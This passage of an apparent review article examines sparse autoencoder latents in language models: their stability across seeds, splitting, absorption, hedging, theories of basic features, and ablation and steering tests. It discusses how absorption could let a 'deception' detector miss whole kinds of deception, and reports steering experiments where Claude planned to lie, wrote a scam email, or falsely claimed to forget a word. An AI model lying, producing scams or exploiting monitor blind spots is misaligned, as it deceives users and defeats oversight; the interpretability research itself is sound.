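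Whether a latent counts as stable depends partly on how many runs are compared. A latent with an 80% chance of recurring in each run will appear in both of two other runs 64% of the time, and Lim and colleagues would then call it stable. With 95 comparison runs, it would almost never reach the 95% cutoff.

Training settings matter at least as much. Lim and colleagues and Jedryszek and Crook both studied the same layer of the same model with TopK SAEs, but Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents were stable, while Jedryszek and Crook found under 2%. Jedryszek and Crook's stricter matching rule explains only part of the gap, since fewer than 10% of their latents matched even on decoder directions alone. Their dictionaries were also twice as large, and other training choices probably contributed. When Lim and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 64 to 256, stability dropped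 from 64% to 3.4%. Many latents never fired at the higher setting, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable.

The share of unstable features also depends on the model and layer. In TopK SAEs with 64 active latents, Gerasimov and colleagues found that it ranged from 0.5% in a later layer of Gemma-2-2B to 47% in a middle layer of Pythia-160M, so the share in one model is a poor predictor of the share in another.

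All these percentages might be lower if the runs had differed in more than the seed. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each trained all their runs on the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues think this probably made their latents easier to match.

### Same direction, different effect

Two latents can have the same direction but fire on different inputs. For example, one might add the direction when "bank" refers to money, and the other when it refers to a river. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that similarity of direction and similarity of firing can vary independently, even in SAEs with perfect reconstruction. Two latents can have identical directions and never fire together, or always fire together and have directions at right angles.

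Stable latents usually have similar activations in both runs. Lim and colleagues compared the activations of matched latents on the same text and found a median correlation of 0.90. The next-closest latent in the other run had a correlation of almost zero.

A harder test is whether matched latents from two training runs have similar effects on the model's output. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a latent from an image model's activations, separately removed its match from another run, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pairs passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions.

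These results suggest that a threshold of 0.7 is too lenient for finding interchangeable latents. Li fitted a rule to predict which pairs would pass, and it required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71. The 30–88% failure rate is for all one-to-one pairs, including those with low cosines, not just for good matches.

### Reproducible artefacts

A latent that appears in every run may still be an artefact of the method. Principal component analysis, for example, gives the same directions, apart from their signs, every time it runs on the same data, as long as no two components have equal variance. It would score a perfect 1 on PW-MCC, but few researchers think its directions are the features a language model uses.

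SAEs trained from different seeds still share a loss function, a sparsity setting and a dataset, and any of these can cause the same error in all of them. In the toy model in *Sparse but Wrong*, for example, SAEs with too few active latents reconstructed better by blending features. Blending has this advantage whatever the seed, so the blends could be highly reproducible. Changing only the seed can't expose an error that every run shares, so varying the dictionary size or the dataset is a more demanding test.

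Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable latents collapsed when they trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, so stability comes partly from the model being studied, not just from the SAE's training procedure. But a reproducible latent might mix several features or represent only part of one. Song and colleagues likewise warn that a highly consistent dictionary can lead to plausible explanations that misrepresent the model.

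## Splitting, absorption and whether basic features exist

The size of the dictionary partly determines whether a latent covers only part of a concept or mixes it with another one. Researchers disagree about whether there is a right size. Some think networks have a fixed set of basic features that a large enough dictionary would find, while others doubt that such a set exists.

### Splitting

As a dictionary grows, several narrow latents often replace one broad one. Researchers call this feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, it split into three latents, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that one Gemma Scope dictionary had separate latents for "starts with lowercase l" and "starts with capital L" instead of a single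 latent for both.

Splitting like this does little harm, because anyone who wants to detect words starting with L can use both latents together. Splitting is a bigger problem when no latent is left for the broad concept. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a dictionary with separate latents for full stops, commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general, even though the model may use that concept.

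### Absorption

In absorption, the broad latent remains but doesn't fire on some tokens it should. In one SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 fires on tokens starting with S. It classifies them fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short", even though a linear probe on the same activations classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires on "short" and its variants, and represents the first letter in place of latent 6510.

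Chanin and colleagues checked this in two ways. Latent 1085's cosine similarity with the probe's "starts with S" direction is only about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction to the reconstruction. Setting latent 1085 to zero also made the model much less confident that "short" starts with S, but had no significant effect when they first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent.

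The model therefore seems to represent the first letter of "short" in the usual way, and the gap is in the SAE. In the online discussion of *A is for Absorption*, co-author Joseph Bloom wrote that the work is about "how SAEs obscure how models work".

Training favours absorption because it reduces the number of active latents. The word "short" would otherwise need two active latents, one for the word and one for its first letter, but with absorption the "short" latent adds both directions by itself.

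| Words | Number | Active latents without absorption | Active latents with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| "short" | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Other words starting with S | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Total | 100 | 105 | 100 |

Reconstruction is perfect with or without absorption, so a penalty on the number of active latents favours absorption. An L1 penalty depends on total strength, which absorption reduces by less. If the two directions are at right angles and every decoder direction has length 1, the "short" latent has to fire at a strength of √2 (about 1.41), and the total strength is about 102 instead of 105. TopK SAEs have no penalty, but they limit how many latents can be active, and absorption frees a place for another latent. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in those SAEs too.

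One latent can replace two only if the strengths of the two features keep a fixed ratio, because a single latent always adds its directions in the same proportion. When Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the broad feature in a toy model, the latent for that feature sometimes fired weakly to make up the difference. They call this partial absorption.

### Absorption rates and what they mean for detectors

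Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in latents that track a token's first letter. They defined the absorption rate as the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that a linear probe classifies correctly. They count a token as absorbed only if every main latent for the letter is inactive and one other latent clearly has the largest effect on the model's answer. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including more than 200 from Gemma Scope, and the rate was higher in larger and sparser SAEs.

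In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Jakub Dvořák repeated the measurement on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, using dictionaries with 16,000 latents. The absorption rate averaged 3.2% and ranged from 12.7% at an L0 of 22 to 1.0% at an L0 of 445. SAEBench reports rates about three times as high for its own JumpReLU SAEs.

Such figures probably understate the problem for spelling, since they leave out partial absorption and absorption spread across several latents. Their implications for other concepts are less clear. Dvořák also tested whether tokens were capitalised. SAEBench's absorption score, which is based only on directions, flagged 12% of test tokens, compared with 3% for a random direction. The original test, which requires an effect on the model's answer, flagged none of 727 tokens in Gemma-2-2B and none of 273 in Gemma-2-9B. These results cover one property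 in one family of models, but they suggest that the two scores aren't interchangeable.

Absorption concentrates a latent's misses in particular cases, so a detector may be inadequate even if it misses only 3% of cases. A latent that misses the word "short" will tend to miss it every time. If a latent for deception had a similar gap, it might miss one whole type of deception.

Anyone who uses a single latent as a detector should therefore test it separately on labelled examples of each common special case. No first-letter latent in the study matched the linear probe on average. Latents in sparser dictionaries had few false alarms but many misses, and those in denser dictionaries had the reverse, so changing the sparsity only exchanged one kind of error for another. Reliable labels are hard to get for a concept like deception, so the cases a latent misses would be hard to find.

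### Hedging

Smaller dictionaries reduce absorption because they have fewer latents to spare for individual words. But *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that they have a different problem, called hedging. If a small SAE has a latent for only one of two correlated features, it mixes part of the other feature into that latent.

In one toy model, an SAE has only one latent to represent two perpendicular features, one broad and one narrow. The broad feature appears alone in 30% of activations and together with the narrow one in 10%. Suppose the encoder and decoder use the same direction. If it points exactly at the broad feature, the mean squared error is 0.10, all of it from the missing narrow feature. Turning it about 17 degrees towards the narrow feature lowers the error to 0.07. Training therefore pushes the latent towards a mixture of the two features, even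 though the pure direction would be easier to interpret.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new latents learned, the extra training should have removed those parts and changed the old latents' directions. The old latents did shift more along the new latents' directions than along random ones. The effect was much stronger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested.

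Making a dictionary larger therefore reduces hedging but tends to increase absorption. Matryoshka SAEs face the same trade-off. Their inner dictionaries protect broad latents from absorption but hedge more because they are small.

### The argument against basic units

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, argue that no dictionary size gives the right set of features. Their argument has four steps:

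1. A set of basic units would be unique, complete and atomic. Nothing would be missing from it, and no unit would break down into simpler ones.
2. Small dictionaries are incomplete, because larger ones contain information that they miss.
3. Large dictionaries are not atomic, because many of their latents are combinations of simpler ones.
4. So there is no single size at which an SAE finds the basic units.

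The evidence for incompleteness comes from stitching, in which Leask and colleagues inserted latents from a large dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent had added new information, and if it got worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information. They did this with GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. A latent usually added new information if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. In the 1,536-latent dictionary, 657 latents were below that threshold when compared with the 768-latent dictionary, including one that fired on the phrase "make sure".

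Training for sparsity can also favour latents that combine features when the dictionary is large. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The second dictionary is sparser, even though "blue square" is no more basic than "blue" or "square".

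To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. It rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 latents. The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

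The result on incompleteness is convincing, but it is weak evidence against basic units. If GPT-2 had 100,000 basic units, a dictionary with 768 latents would miss most of them. The argument against basic units therefore depends mainly on the claim that large dictionaries contain combinations.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. By a rough calculation, it could have explained only 10–15% if those directions had been random, so they have parts in common. But this doesn't prove that the Einstein latent is a combination. The model might have a separate direction for Einstein that lies near its directions for scientists and Germany, since related things often have similar representations. The remaining 45% of the variance could include whatever is specific to Einstein.

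Leask and colleagues are unsure whether basic units exist. They studied only two language models and did not test very large dictionaries. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Concepts that lie on curves

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, question whether individual directions are the right units. They argue that many concepts lie on manifolds, meaning curved shapes that occupy only a few dimensions. Such a concept has many valid decompositions.

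Suppose a model arranges the days of the week evenly around a circle. Monday is due east and the days run anticlockwise, so Wednesday is at about 103 degrees. The table shows three dictionaries that rebuild Wednesday's position exactly.

| Dictionary | Latents active on Wednesday |
|---|---|
| East, north, west and south | North at 0.97, west at 0.22 |
| The same four directions turned by 45 degrees | North-west at 0.85, north-east at 0.53 |
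| One latent for each day | Wednesday at 1.00 |

Any other rotation of the four directions would work equally well, so there are infinitely many valid dictionaries. Sparsity favours one latent per day, but that solution works only because there are exactly seven days, and a continuous quantity like temperature does not divide naturally into a fixed number of pieces.

Bhalla and colleagues found such curves in Llama 3.1 8B by giving it sentences that differed in only one thing, such as the day, the temperature or a person's age. Moving an activation gradually from Wednesday to Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the positions along the curve. They then trained SAEs of five designs on the same layer. In all five, many latents covered overlapping stretches of each curve, rather than a small, fixed group representing the whole concept. For years,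 some latents fired on years with the same last digit, while others carried information about the decade.

*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plainer account that the interpretability company Goodfire published in May 2026, gives temperature as an example. A latent labeled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the curve, and a latent about extreme heat fires at the other. Both labels are accurate, but neither shows that the model represents temperature on a scale.

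If this account is right, two training runs could divide the same curve in different places, which would explain some of the differences between seeds. It would also complicate any study that compares latents by direction. Bhalla and colleagues failed to group the latents belonging to one curve by similarity of direction, but had much more success using patterns of firing together.

The account may apply to only some concepts. Bhalla and colleagues chose concepts that vary continuously or have a natural order, and nobody knows what share of a model's features do. Arabic script, for instance, has no obvious scale. However, latents can fail to match concepts one to one even when there is no obvious curve. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that in a language-model task about words, one concept typically corresponded to several latents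 and one latent to several concepts.

### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the most direct case for basic features. They start from a single postulate, a strict version of the superposition hypothesis, which says that every representation is exactly a weighted sum of fixed directions, called atoms, with at most K active for any input. The postulate also requires the directions to differ enough that the strength of each atom can be recovered from the sum.

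Peng and colleagues prove from this that the atoms are unique if the inputs are rich enough, meaning that every combination of K atoms occurs and their strengths vary freely. Under these conditions, no other dictionary can describe all the representations exactly with fewer active features per input. A dictionary can have fewer directions only if it sometimes uses at least twice as many at once. A dictionary with the same size and sparsity as the atoms must consist of those atoms.

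The nine-latent dictionary represents a blue square with one active latent where the "real" features need two, which seems to contradict this theorem. However, a "blue square" latent adds blue and square in a fixed ratio, so nine such latents can't rebuild every input if the strengths of colour and shape vary independently. Absorption in Chanin and colleagues' toy model was also only partial when feature strengths varied. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how freely feature strengths vary in real models, which is an empirical question.

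Real SAEs probably have fewer latents than there are atoms, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a further result, the recovery principle. With suitable sparsity and varied enough data, a small dictionary that reconstructs nearly as well as possible for its size will find the most common atoms, and larger ones will find more. This leads to three predictions:

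- Many latents in a small dictionary should have matches in every larger dictionary trained on the same data.
- Dictionaries trained on different data should share the features that are common in both.
- Large enough dictionaries should contain both broad features and their special cases, so a broad feature lost to splitting should eventually return.

### How the predictions fared

Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models, one from Google's Gemini family and one based on Llama. Embedding models turn a whole text into a single vector, mostly for search and comparison.

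In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 72.6% of directions for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the Llama-based model had a match in every larger dictionary. Matching latents by activations instead gave 59.7% and 66.4%. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26–59% of directions matched. For principal component analysis, the share was mostly 0% and never above 15%, so similar data alone doesn't produce this much agreement.

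These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that larger dictionaries simply break everything into smaller pieces. But the matching threshold of 0.7 is low enough that some split features could still count as matches. A narrow latent that points halfway between a broad feature and a special case at right angles to it has a cosine of 0.71 with the broad feature. Similarly, when matching by activations, a narrow latent that fires on half of the inputs that activate a broad one, and on nothing else, can have a correlation of about 0.7 with it. Peng and colleagues have some further evidence against splitting as the explanation, since larger dictionaries contained about as many broad features as smaller ones.

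The 70% figure is also a share of the small dictionary's latents. The persistent latents number about 3,000, just over 2% of the largest dictionary. Leask and colleagues instead examined how many latents in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one. The two findings are compatible, because a large dictionary can keep most of a small one's latents and still consist mainly of new ones.

Peng and colleagues tested the prediction about broad features on labelled examples of word prefixes, cities and species. On average, dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents recovered both broad and narrow features best. In one clear case of loss and return, the best latent for words starting with "a" became a worse classifier as the dictionary grew to middle sizes, then improved again at larger ones.

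However, the larger dictionaries also had more active latents, up to 128 per input compared with 32 in the smallest. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest, the dip disappeared. The feature had apparently been lost because the sparsity limit was too tight, so its return is not good evidence that size alone restores lost features. Dvořák's finding that absorption rates fell steeply as L0 rose is consistent with this.

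### How far the atomic theory reaches

The results may not apply to the intermediate activations of a language model. An embedding summarises a text and is its model's final output, whereas most SAE research studies activations for individual tokens, which later layers then use. Stable features in embeddings could largely reflect the topics of the texts.

Real data also cannot fully satisfy the theory's assumptions. The uniqueness theorem requires every combination of K atoms to occur, but no token starts with both S and T. The recovery principle has weaker requirements, and a version of it covers features with special cases, but it still assumes that each activation is an exact sparse sum. Engels and colleagues' work on reconstruction error suggests that part of a real activation may not be a sparse sum. A circle like the one for the days of the week also violates the postulate, because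 its four directions lie in one plane and different sets of strengths can give the same point.

Researchers must also choose the sparsity without knowing K. Simulations by Peng and colleagues suggest that the choice need not be exact, but *Sparse but Wrong* shows in a toy model that too few active latents can favour blended features.

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the experimental results. If the frequency of the atoms falls with the square of their rank, the theorem guarantees a number of recovered atoms that grows only as the square root of the dictionary's size. For 4,096 latents, that number is 64 times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The 70% figure is therefore consistent with the theory but doesn't follow from it.

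### What would decide the question

Leask and colleagues treat latents in large dictionaries as combinations of simpler latents from small ones, while Peng and colleagues treat latents in small dictionaries as mixtures of purer latents from large ones. For example, one latent in Peng and colleagues' 4,096-latent dictionary fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, and their largest dictionary has separate latents for these. Being able to write one set of directions in terms of another doesn't show which set is more basic.

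A better test would use an intermediate layer of a language model and broad concepts with known special cases, such as a word's first letter. Researchers would hold L0 fixed at a suitable level, double the dictionary size repeatedly and measure how often the broad latent fires when it should. If the atomic theory is right, the latent might miss some cases at middle dictionary sizes, but it should miss fewer as the dictionary grows further, until it does about as well as a linear probe. If sparsity keeps producing finer combinations, the latent should miss more and more cases as the dictionary grows.

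Concepts represented as curves, such as temperature, need a separate test. If the atomic theory is right, latents for temperature should divide the scale at the same points in every large dictionary, whatever the seed or training data. If Bhalla and colleagues are right, the dividing points should move from run to run, but the latents together should still cover the same curve. Each account could be right about some concepts.

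So far, absorption in language models has become worse as dictionaries have grown. This fits the argument against basic units, but the atomic theory also allows for absorption at intermediate sizes. If absorption disappeared in larger dictionaries at a fixed L0, that would be strong evidence for the theory. If it persisted, that would be weaker evidence against the theory, because nobody knows how many atoms a model has and any dictionary tested might still be too small.

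## Whether the model uses the feature: ablation and steering

A latent that fires only on deceptive text, in every training run, could still track something that the rest of the network ignores. It is easy to run together three claims about such a latent:

1. The information is present in the activations. Observing the network is enough to show this.
2. Later layers read the information, so removing it changes the output.
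3. Changing the information changes behaviour in the way the latent's label predicts.

None of these claims implies the next. The random copies of BERT, for example, held information about the sentiment of film reviews that no later layer had learned to use. If removing a "deception" latent only makes the model less fluent, later layers use the latent, but the label doesn't describe its role.

### Three kinds of intervention

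In ablation, a researcher passes an activation x through the SAE, sets latent j to zero and decodes the result. She then adds back the SAE's reconstruction error, x − x̂, so that it doesn't count as an effect of the ablation. Most of the terms cancel:

x′ = (x̂ − zⱼdⱼ) + (x − x̂) = x − zⱼdⱼ

The remaining layers continue from x′, and she compares the output with the original.

Steering with an SAE often works like ablation, except that researchers set the latent to a chosen value c instead of zero, which they call clamping. The new activation is x + (c − zⱼ)dⱼ.

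Patching copies a value from one prompt to another. A standard test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". The researcher records an activation on this prompt, inserts it into a run with different names and calculates

recovery = (patched score − unpatched score) / (original score − unpatched score)

The score is the logit difference, which is the log odds of "Mary" over "John". *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) found that patching a single attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) gave a recovery of 1.02, where 1 is full recovery.

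Ablating latents one at a time is slow, so researchers often use attribution, which estimates each latent's effect from the slope of the output at the current activation. On two prompts, Templeton and colleagues found that the true effect of ablation correlated at 0.81 with attribution but only 0.12 with activation strength. When Claude 3 Sonnet had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the California latent had one of the five largest effects on the answer but was only the 97th most active. The researchers call this example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that a strongly active latent may matter less than a weakly active one.

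### How interventions can mislead

Steering often pushes activations outside their normal range. Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp latents beyond any value observed in the SAE's training data. They suspect this is because related latents normally fire together, while they changed only one. Clamping a latent to around 100 times its observed maximum typically made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. An effect at 10 times the maximum shows that the network can respond to a direction, but is weaker evidence of what the direction does at ordinary strengths.

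Ablation can miss a feature's role because other parts of the network compensate. If either of two latents is enough to produce an answer, ablating one doesn't change the answer, even though the network uses both. A latent may also capture only part of a feature, so ablating it leaves the rest in place. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports that cases with an above-median match between SAE latents and a model's activations were only 8% more likely than average to have an above-median effect from ablation.

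Side effects are a third problem. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. For each value, such as past tense, they found the latent that correlated with it best, clamped it to five times its maximum and used probes on the final layer to measure the change in every concept. They defined selectivity as

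selectivity = change in the target value / total change in all values of the other concepts

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and SAE. At a selectivity of 0.29, the unintended changes add up to about 3.4 times the intended one. They are spread over seven to nine other values, so a typical unintended change would be a little under half the size of the intended one.

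Most latents were good predictors of only one concept, so the side effects of steering were hard to predict from observation alone. Interactions between latents don't explain these side effects, because steering two latents together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. The strong clamping may have made the side effects worse.

### The Golden Gate Bridge and other latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

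*Scaling Monosemanticity* is the best-known use of steering to test SAE latents. Templeton and colleagues took their latents from a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and first checked what made some of them fire. Claude 3 Opus graded about 1,000 activations of the Golden Gate Bridge latent and rated the strong ones highly consistent with its label. The latent also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

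When the researchers clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent to 10 times its maximum activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping a latent for transport infrastructure to five times its maximum made Claude mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

A latent for errors in code gives better evidence, because the researchers changed it in both directions. When they set it high, Claude produced a false error message for correct code, and when they set it to a large negative value, Claude predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. General disruption of the network would be unlikely to cause both effects.

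Some of the latents concerned safety. Clamping a secrecy latent to five times its maximum made Claude plan, in a scratchpad, to lie to the user. Another latent made it write a scam email that it would normally refuse to write. When asked to forget a word, Claude ordinarily claims that it has, though a model of this kind cannot. Clamping a latent for internal conflict to twice its maximum made Claude reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. Clamping a latent for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

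The researchers thought many of these latents seemed plausibly useful for safety, but explicitly did not claim that they were. They wrote that the existence of such latents should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, since a model can represent the concept of lying, or be able to lie, without actually lying. They also did not claim to have found all of the model's features. Claude could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

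The experiments support the third claim for several individual latents under strong clamping, but they don't show what share of the millions of latents would pass the same test.

### A latent labelled "deception"

The largest of these dictionaries has a latent described as "Descriptions of people fooling, tricking, or deceiving others". Suppose someone wants to use it to detect when Claude is lying. The seven questions from the start apply as follows.

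| Question | Evidence, or what to check |
|---|---|
| Does the dictionary fit the activations? | It explains at least 65% of the variance, so information about deception could lie in the rest. |
| Does the description match? | A fair test needs near misses, such as sarcasm, fiction and hypothetical cases. |
| Would a control score as well? | With millions of latents, some will match a small set of lies by chance. The same search on a partly random SAE would show how closely. |
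| Does another run find it? | Anthropic's three dictionaries differ in size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the seed. |
| Does it cover the concept whole? | Probably not. The same dictionary has separate latents for misleading the public and for pretending to do things. |
| Does the model use it? | Clamping the secrecy latent made Claude plan a lie. A stronger test would ablate the deception latent when Claude lies without steering. |
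| Does it beat a simpler method? | The obvious rival is a linear probe trained on the same labelled lies. |

A latent could pass the first five tests and still respond only to text about deception. It might fire on stories about con artists but not when Claude itself deceives someone.

*Case Study*, an unsigned web page that assesses SAE features against a long list of criteria but reports no new experiments, makes the related point that a "deception" latent might respond to formal language that often accompanies deception. It also says that clamping at 10 times normal strength or more produces incoherent text, which conflicts with Anthropic's account of the Golden Gate Bridge latent.

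### Latents that detect a concept but do not produce it

Researchers usually choose a latent for steering by looking at the texts on which it fires. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested whether this works in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 100 random latents from each layer. For each latent, they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder direction would promote most if it fed straight into the model's output. They then calculated two scores:

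- The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the latent most strongly that are also on the list.
- The output score measures how much strong steering promotes a token from the list after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high mainly in the first half of the network, and output scores in the last third. One latent in layer 8 fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Steering with it had no useful effect until, at high strength, the model repeated "school" as if continuing the word "primary". A latent in layer 22 had a low input score and a high output score, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

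Latents in the middle layers mostly scored low on both measures. The model may still use them through later layers, since the list includes only tokens that a direction promotes directly.

Arad and colleagues report that discarding latents with low output scores improves steering two- to threefold, but that gain is relative to previously published scores on AxBench, a steering benchmark. For two layers of Gemma-2-9B, the published SAE scores were 0.191 and 0.140, and the filtered latents scored 0.546 and 0.470. When the researchers reran the test without the filter, they got 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter itself raised the scores by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. The higher averages also cover fewer concepts because the filter drops latents.

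*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that choosing the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour is suboptimal across several tasks and steering methods.

### A comparison with known concepts

For the sentence about Mary and John, earlier research had established which facts GPT-2 small uses: the name that should come next, the repeated name and the order of the two. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used this knowledge to build a dictionary from labelled prompts. The direction for "the answer is Mary", for instance, is

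u(Mary) = average activation when the answer is Mary − average activation over all prompts

To change the answer from John to Mary, the researchers subtracted u(John) from the activation and added u(Mary). They then tried to make the same edit with an SAE by removing one latent and adding another. An edit succeeded if GPT-2 predicted the same next token as it did when they inserted an activation from a real prompt with the new name.

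They also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced, because an SAE with one latent for every combination of names and order could succeed by replacing the whole activation without separating the three facts.

TopK and gated SAEs, two recent designs, came close to the labelled dictionary, especially when the researchers could pick the active latents that worked best instead of those that best matched the concept. ReLU SAEs were clearly worse. An SAE with a frozen random decoder also did much worse, so the learned directions mattered. Korznikov and colleagues likewise found that an SAE with a completely frozen decoder scored well below the trained SAE on editing facts.

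However, Makelov and colleagues trained the successful SAEs on prompts from the task itself and allowed the TopK SAEs exactly three active latents, one for each fact. ReLU SAEs trained on ordinary web text did even worse than those trained on the task. The study shows that latents can give precise control under unusually favourable conditions, but not that latents from a general-purpose dictionary will.

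### How much force selective latents have

In May 2026, Munigety proposed testing latents in five stages: state in advance what would count as evidence, extract candidates, intervene on them, repeat the tests under changed conditions, and assess them as monitors. Munigety tried this on the same GPT-2 task with a small SAE of 1,024 latents, trained on 2,000 task prompts.

The ten most selective latents each fired strongly when a particular name was the answer and weakly when it was the repeated name. Ablating one lowered the logit difference, which started at about 3.7, by 0.30 to 1.16 on prompts where its name was the answer. A drop of 0.7 cuts the odds in favour of the correct name from about 42 to 1 to 21 to 1, so the model still nearly always picks the correct name. All ten latents affected the output to some extent, but we can't tell from ten hand-picked latents how often selective latents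 have no effect.

When Munigety ablated the 15 most selective latents together, GPT-2 still answered 98% of prompts correctly. Munigety concludes that the network has redundant ways to do the task. This is plausible, but the top ten latents each respond to a different name, and ablating one has almost no effect on prompts about the others. Ablating all 15 therefore probably removed only about one relevant latent from each prompt. Ablating every latent that responds to one particular name would test redundancy better.

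More selective latents tended to have smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56. With only ten latents, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so this is at most weak evidence of a relationship.

When Munigety reworded the prompts, the latents fired only 10–20% less strongly and still detected their names perfectly, but the average effect of ablation fell from 0.89 to 0.42. (In another experiment in the paper, the original average was 0.67, which would make the drop 37% instead of 53%.) A latent can therefore remain a reliable detector in a new setting even though ablating it changes the output much less.

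### What circuit diagrams leave out

Researchers also combine latents into circuit diagrams, with arrows showing how latents affect one another and the output. SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, so a diagram without error terms describes an altered network. Adding the error term x − x̂ wherever the diagram uses an SAE makes it exact, but some of the computation then passes through components that nobody has labelled.

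Makelov and colleagues tested whether the error terms carried information GPT-2 needed for the name task. They replaced activations with the average over all prompts plus the error term, which removes what the latents contribute to each prompt. If the latents captured everything relevant, GPT-2 should do no better than with the average alone. ReLU SAEs trained on the task did well on this test, but those trained on web text did not. A circuit diagram built from a general-purpose dictionary can therefore look complete while omitting information the model uses. Anyone publishing such a diagram should report how much of the effect on the output passes through the error terms.

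### What a convincing test includes

A causal test needs matched controls because removing any set of active latents may impair the model. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, gave Gemma-2-2B tasks that required it to follow a pattern set out in the prompt. In one task, certain pairs of words required a particular answer. They found nine latents in a TopK SAE that were active on at least 90% of the examples, and ablated them together on prompts that the model had answered correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. When they ablated 20 other sets of nine latents with similar firing rates and strengths, accuracy averaged 93.6%. On a copying task with a ReLU SAE, the gap was much smaller, at 95.7% against 98.3% for the controls.

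Steering experiments also need controls. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) studied directions calculated from labelled examples in four language models. One such direction is the difference between the average activations for texts with and without a concept. Random directions of the same length influenced the output about half as much. A change in the output is therefore weak evidence unless it is larger than the change a random direction would cause, or clearly related to the concept.

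The test should also vary the dose, starting within the latent's normal range and recording the effect at each step. For small doses, Shafran and Geva show that the change in the probability of words related to a concept is approximately

dose × capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how strongly the output reacts to the direction overall. Responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)), where P is the current probability of the concept's words. Alignment is the correlation between the words the direction promotes and the concept's words, so it can be negative.

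Responsiveness is 0.5 when P is 50% but only about 0.03 when P is 0.1%, so the same dose can have a sixteenth of the effect in a context where the concept is unlikely, even if nothing else changes. If alignment is negative, steering suppresses the concept it was meant to promote.

Hoang and colleagues found similar variation with SAE latents, few of which pushed the output in the same direction across contexts. For example, a latent that helps the model copy a word may promote a different word in each prompt. A dose curve from one prompt is therefore not enough to characterize a latent's effect, and the model may still use a latent whose effect is inconsistent.

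Side effects, including changes in fluency and in unrelated concepts, need to be measured at every steering strength. Comparing directions at the same strength can be misleading, because a direction that has little effect on the target concept will seem to have few side effects. It is fairer to adjust the strength of each direction until they all change the target concept by the same amount, and then compare their side effects.

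## Usefulness compared with simpler methods

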